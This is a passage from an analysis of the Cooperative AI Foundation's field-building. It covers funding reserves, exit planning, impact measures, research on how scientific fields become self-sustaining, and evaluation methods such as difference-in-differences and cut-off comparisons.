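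A safer minimum reserve would cover every payment CAIF has led researchers to expect, including those it could legally withhold, plus the cost of a small staff to make the payments. If the first fellows had three years left, their share would be about £750,000. Holding this reserve would leave less money for new research, but CAIF could keep funding current doctorates if it lost its main funder.

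To exit well, a funder also needs to set a date. If it plans to leave in five years, it can tell grantees now, reduce its payments gradually, and stop admitting students it cannot support to the end. The John M. Olin Foundation closed in 2005, as its founder had wished, after American law schools had made law and economics part of their ordinary teaching. CAIF could apply a similar test to each type of work it supports. For example, once universities, public agencies or companies have paid for postdoctoral posts in cooperative AI for three years running, CAIF could stop paying for them and move the money to work that still has no other sponsor.

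## Judging whether the field-building worked

A charity can count its grants and events as soon as they happen, but it wants to know how many people now study its questions who otherwise would not, whether they could continue without its money, and whether anybody uses their results. These outcomes take years to appear, and by then many other things could have caused them.

### Measures from weak to strong

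The table starts with the weakest measure and ends with the strongest.

| Measure | Example from CAIF | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Summer schools for 46 people in 2024, over 65 in 2025 and 45 in 2026 | Attendance depends on the budget and the venue as much as on the field |
| Participants' opinions | 74 per cent of the 2024 school felt more motivated to pursue a career in the field | Guests are often grateful, and motivation fades |
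| Papers and entrants | 197 participants in the Concordia contest | Researchers may have written the papers anyway, or may enter a contest and never return |
| People who stay | PhD fellows who later worked on the Cape Town programme | They may stay only while the same funder pays them |
| Money from other sources | The joint call of June 2026 | New funders may be following a commercial trend |
| Use by AI developers or governments | CAIF's suggestions for a European code of practice | Officials may have had the same idea, or may adopt the wording and change nothing |

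A useless programme could do well on the first two measures. In its trustees' report for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) listed 11 planned activities, nine completed and two still in progress. This suggests that the staff were busy, but such a list can grow even when researchers receive less money. In the same year, CAIF's grants fell from £1.81 million to £1.03 million, while its spending on events rose by more than two-thirds, to about £250,000.

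Applicant numbers are just as ambiguous. Most of the roughly 350 grant applications that CAIF received in 2024 were out of scope, so the total doesn't necessarily show strong demand. Paper counts can mislead in a different way, because several funders can claim the same paper. If CAIF and Macroscopic both counted all of FOCAL's papers, for example, their combined total would include each paper twice.

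Retention is a better measure if the evaluator also asks who pays the salaries. Suppose 14 of 20 former fellows still work in the field after five years, but nine of those 14 hold posts funded by the charity that paid for their fellowships. The charity could report that 70 per cent had stayed, although only 25 per cent had stayed in posts it didn't fund.

Funding from other organizations is harder for a charity to arrange by itself, but it can still be hard to interpret. The $10 million for the joint call presumably includes whatever CAIF contributes. Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a university notice about the call, lists three recent papers as the call's inspiration, the first from Google DeepMind. CAIF may have persuaded the other partners to fund this research, or Google may have wanted it anyway and found CAIF a convenient partner.

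CAIF's strongest claim is about the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 it presented a short version of its draft report on multi-agent risks to the officials and experts preparing the code, and joined their working groups on classifying and reducing risks. CAIF says later drafts included most of the additions it had proposed on multi-agent risks. If so, a small charity influenced what regulators ask of the largest AI companies, using research it had not yet published. Tilli's summary of the impact report was more cautious. He wrote only that CAIF had engaged productively and argued for including these risks.

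An outsider could check the claim by comparing CAIF's submission with the drafts before and after it. They could also check whether any company had tested several agents together because of the code. But other participants may have asked for the same changes. Stronger measures are closer to what the funder wants, but they are no easier to credit to the funder.

### CAIF's 2025 Impact Report

CAIF's first impact report, published in March 2025, covers its work from its founding to the end of 2024. Its best-known figure comes from the summer school survey, in which 74 per cent of respondents reported increased motivation. That would be 34 people if all 46 attendees answered. If only 27 answered, it would be 20 people, and CAIF would know of increased motivation in only 43 per cent of attendees.

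Most of the attendees had just started a doctorate in a related subject or hoped to start one soon. A student who was already almost certain to enter the field could truthfully report feeling more motivated even if the school had no effect on that decision. The question was still worth asking, because surveys of this kind are better at detecting failure than at proving success. If only 20 per cent had said yes, CAIF would have had good reason to redesign the school.

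The survey of the 2024 retreat, which had 38 participants, has the same limits. Most respondents also told the Cooperative AI Foundation that the event had helped them clarify their research priorities.

CAIF did not claim to have stronger evidence, which was fair at the time. Tilli acknowledged that many of the research projects had not finished, and the first PhD fellows had only just been chosen. But she also saw "many early indications that our work seems promising", citing growing momentum in the field and more openness among policymakers. Commercial interest in AI agents would have produced both without CAIF.

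The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) intended the impact report to be the first in a series, and said it would begin to track results "against expectations from year to year" and explain what had worked best. By September 2026, its blog listed announcements, research posts and accounts of individual events, but no second impact report. Those accounts are useful, but readers cannot use them to compare a year's results with CAIF's expectations.

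A sceptic would first ask how the survey questions were worded and how many people answered. They would then ask for a list, anonymised if necessary, of what the 46 attendees of 2024 and the rejected applicants were doing two years later. CAIF could compile most of this in a few days.

The sceptic would also want to know what CAIF predicted before each activity, and which activities it would not repeat. CAIF can write candidly about failure, as it did after its disappointing 2024 grant round. Somebody outside the foundation should check the main figures, because a closer analysis of the Concordia contest found far fewer convincing improvements than CAIF had announced.

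### When a field can survive without its founder

A funder has clearly succeeded in building a field if it can leave and the research continues. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied how fields reach this point in 2021. They call a field self-sustaining if it can attract "the necessary funds and expertise for future work" without depending on a particular small group of people or funders. Their definition has three core elements:

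- Researchers can expect consistent funding from diverse sources.
- Many research groups regularly apply for that funding.
- The field has a clear identity, with shared goals, shared basic knowledge and agreement on the main problems.

Quantum computing shows the difference. In 1993 a few theorists were working on it with money for basic physics, and the subject could have faded away. The next year Peter Shor discovered how a quantum computer could break widely used codes. By 1996 the American government was organising workshops and inviting research proposals, and Snodin and Kinniment judge that the field was self-sustaining by then.

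They examined ten fields, each devoted to developing a technology, including fusion power, RNA vaccines, lab-grown meat and early AI. For each year, mostly from 1920 to 2020, they recorded whether 29 conditions held. These included early prototypes, a prestigious advocate, and at least $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from funders who accepted a real risk of failure. They then chose the year, if any, in which each field became self-sustaining. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, working mostly from Wikipedia and web searches.

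Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The fastest, the design of genetic circuits in cells, took five years, and lab-grown meat took 63. The average is 23.5 years for the eight successes, and 31 for all ten when Snodin allows for the two that had not yet succeeded.

Fields that met more of the conditions were more likely to be self-sustaining. A field that met fewer than 13 was unlikely to become so in the following year, while one that met more than 20 had a fairly good chance. Prototypes, networks of researchers and money from risk-tolerant funders usually appeared in the 20 years before a field became self-sustaining. Several fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate or public awareness.

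For a funder, Snodin's most important conclusion is that risk-tolerant funding does not seem to be sufficient by itself. All eight successful fields had such funding first, sometimes for more than ten years. But the two unsuccessful fields, Drexler's molecular nanotechnology and a programme to repair the damage that causes ageing, had also had it for a decade or more. Both lacked prototypes and had met resistance from mainstream scientists.

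Snodin gave several reasons for caution about these results. He and Kinniment chose fields they knew or could easily read about, and they may have come across the two failures because both subjects attract futurists. The same person also recorded a field's conditions and chose the year it became self-sustaining, and may have unconsciously favoured a year in which several conditions were first met. This would make the conditions look more important than they were. Snodin found a pattern in the data that could be a sign of this bias, although real turning points could also explain it. Three of the conditions, including risk-tolerant funding, are also almost part of the definition of a self-sustaining field.

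The link between the number of conditions and success held up when Snodin dropped three fields at random or moved the dates by a few years. But some of the dates are still debatable. In *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, Snodin and Kinniment say that lab-grown meat became self-sustaining in 2013, when a public tasting of a prototype burger attracted wide attention. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had paid for the event, which could suggest that the field still needed a rich patron. A field can also stop being self-sustaining. Kinniment judged that AI became self-sustaining with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, but Snodin noted that it had arguably lost that status at some point between 1960 and 2000.

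### Is cooperative AI self-sustaining?

Cooperative AI does not yet meet the first part of this definition. Funding comes from more sources than it did in 2021, most notably ARIA's programme and the joint call. But researchers cannot count on either being repeated, and CAIF still relies on Macroscopic for nearly all its income.

It is harder to judge whether the field would last without CAIF. The number of groups applying to other funders for research on cooperation between AI systems would be a better measure than CAIF's own application numbers. If CAIF closed, Conitzer and Foerster would probably continue, because they have university posts and other support. The PhD fellowship, the summer school and the retreat would probably stop unless someone else took them over.

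The field is closest to meeting the third part, because it has a name, a founding agenda and the 2025 report on multi-agent risks. There is still some doubt, because the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) has said that its understanding of "cooperative AI" may need to change. The largest funding call in the field's history has "AI Safety" and "Multi-Agent World" in its title but not "cooperative AI". Research on multi-agent safety could become self-sustaining while the older name disappears. CAIF should decide now whether it would count that as success. It probably should count it if the new field still studies agents whose owners have different interests.

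The median of 18 years is not much use as a forecast. Counting from the first workshop in 2020 gives 2038. But Snodin and Kinniment count from when somebody first deliberately explores a technology, and Kraus was already writing about cooperation between self-interested machines in 1997. Counting from then gives 2015, before the field had its name. Snodin and Kinniment also looked for cases with a single technological goal, which cooperative AI lacks.

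A field can also be independent of any one funder without doing good. A commenter on Snodin's post pointed out that a field could meet the definition with money from several companies that wanted to influence its findings, perhaps to avoid regulation. Such a field might be worth less than a smaller one with a few well-intentioned donors. This is a real possibility for cooperative AI, because companies that sell AI agents are the most obvious source of new money.

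### The boom in AI agents

Commercial interest in AI agents rose sharply after 2023, as companies began to connect language models to software that could browse, buy and write code. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) reported that 97 companies had joined the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for the shared technology behind agents, less than three months after it was created. Nalley chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon's cloud business, so he has an interest in presenting it as a success, but the membership count is easy to check.

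According to the Charity Commission, CAIF spent about £92,000 in its 2022 accounts and £2.35 million in 2023. The boom in AI agents began at almost the same time, which makes CAIF's effect hard to evaluate, because a rise in papers, students or funders after 2023 could be due to either.

The usual remedy is to compare cooperative AI with similar topics that had no such funder. This is the difference-in-differences method used in the study of scientific prizes. In an example with invented figures, cooperative AI and five matched topics each produce 100 papers a year before the funder starts.

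| Topic | Papers a year before | Papers a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI | 100 | 300 |
| Automated negotiation | 100 | 300 |
| Security of AI agents | 100 | 300 |
| Fair division | 100 | 200 |
| Voting theory | 100 | 200 |
| Robot teamwork | 100 | 200 |
| Average of the five matched topics | 100 | 240 |

The funder could point to growth of 200 papers. But the matched topics grew by an average of 140 without its help, which leaves 60 papers that it might have caused, or 30 per cent of the growth. In proportional terms,

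(300/100) / (240/100) = 1.25

so cooperative AI produces 25 per cent more papers than it would have if it had grown like the matched topics. If the funder spent $6 million to achieve this, each additional paper a year cost $100,000 rather than the $30,000 it might have advertised.

Even 60 may be far too high. Negotiation and agent security, the two topics in the table that companies selling AI agents care about most, grew exactly as fast as cooperative AI. The funder's estimated effect is zero if the evaluator compares cooperative AI only with those two, and 100 if the evaluator uses only the other three. All five topics matched cooperative AI perfectly before the boom, so their earlier growth doesn't show which comparison is right. The evaluator has to judge how strongly the boom affected each topic, and a funder who chooses the comparison after seeing the results will be tempted to pick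 the flattering one.

Relabelling causes another error. Suppose 40 of the 300 cooperative AI papers would have been published anyway under the five matched topics, eight in each. Cooperative AI would then have had 260 papers, and the matched topics would have averaged 248 rather than 240. The apparent effect falls from 60 papers to 12, because relabelling had both raised the cooperative AI count and lowered the matched average.

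Matching can also make a funder look less effective than it was. CAIF has paid for research on combining people's preferences, which may have produced papers that a database would classify as voting theory. CAIF would then have caused part of the growth in that topic. A simple count also gives a routine paper the same weight as one that leads a company to change how it tests its agents.

An evaluator could reduce the effect of the boom by counting only the work that companies have least reason to support. In their joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and its partners observe that most current systems are teams of agents run by one organisation. Companies will pay to make such teams work, but they have less reason to study what happens when agents with different owners threaten or deceive one another. The evaluator could ask readers to sort a sample of papers by whether the agents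 have one owner or several, without telling them who funded each paper. Growth in papers on agents with different owners would be better evidence that CAIF's field-building worked than growth in the total, though still not proof.

### A plan to set up before spending

A funder can avoid some of these problems only by preparing before its first grant. Suppose a new charity plans to spend $3 million a year for ten years on a research field. It should first write down what it expects to happen with and without its programme, including numbers and dates, because nobody can reconstruct these expectations honestly once the results are known.

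The next step is to establish a baseline of how many people, groups and papers the field has now, and who pays for them. Papers are hard to count. Snodin and Kinniment tried to date the fields they studied by counting papers, but gave up. Their searches returned many irrelevant papers and probably missed relevant ones, especially from the early years, before researchers had agreed on terms. They also doubted that even a perfect count could show whether a field was self-sustaining.

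The charity can at least measure the errors in its search. Suppose the search finds 300 papers, and readers judge half of a sample relevant, which suggests that about 150 of the 300 are relevant. Specialists separately name 50 papers that belong to the field, and the search has found only 30 of them. It therefore catches about 60 per cent of the relevant papers, and the true total is nearer 150/0.6, or 250. The charity should repeat both checks at every review, because a field's vocabulary changes. It should also search for the subject's older names, so that it doesn't mistake a change of name for growth.

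The best way to measure an award's effect on people is the cut-off method, which compares recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out. In its first fellowship round, the Cooperative AI Foundation judged about 45 applications relevant and of high quality but rejected roughly 29 of them, and those applicants' later careers would be worth following. Its grant round that year produced no similar group, but the two-stage process it introduced in 2025 should help, because applicants rejected after writing a full proposal have already passed the first stage.

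Before choosing its priorities, the charity will probably reject some topics that were almost as promising as the ones it picks. It should publish a list of these near-misses and track them alongside the topics it chose. This comparison accounts for selection better than matching on past growth alone, because the same people judged all the topics using the same information. The charity should also record in advance which topics companies are likely to care about, and report the results separately for those and for the rest.

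The last part of the plan is a date for deciding whether to stop. Seven of the eight successful fields in Snodin and Kinniment's study needed at least 16 years to become self-sustaining, so a funder that demanded independence after five years would have abandoned nearly all of them. But the two unsuccessful fields show that a funder can wait decades without success. The charity therefore needs earlier signs of progress, and the table gives an example of what it might require.

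| Review | Reasons to continue | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | At least half of all proposals are in scope, and ten groups outside the founders' circle have applied | Close the weakest programme or redesign it |
| Year 6 | Funders with no ties to the charity provide a third of the field's money, and fellows work in the field more often than near-misses do | Start no new programmes and keep existing promises |
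| Year 10 | Most groups could continue without the charity, and a developer or government has changed a test or rule because of the research | Leave over three years |

These thresholds are only illustrations, and a sensible board might continue a programme that narrowly misses one. They are written down so that the board has to explain that decision. If the fellowship is small, the year 6 comparison will also be too imprecise to show on its own whether to continue. Staff will nearly always find reasons to carry on, so the charity should pay an outsider to write the best case for stopping, and let trustees whose income does not depend on the programme decide.

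None of this needs to cost much. Three per cent of CAIF's 2024 spending, about £52,000, would have been enough for a part-time evaluator. CAIF can no longer record what it expected in 2021, but it can reconstruct much of the baseline from the dates on papers. The joint call gives it a better opportunity, because the partners can save the reviewers' final ranking in a spreadsheet before they announce the winners, then follow the strong applicants who weren't funded.
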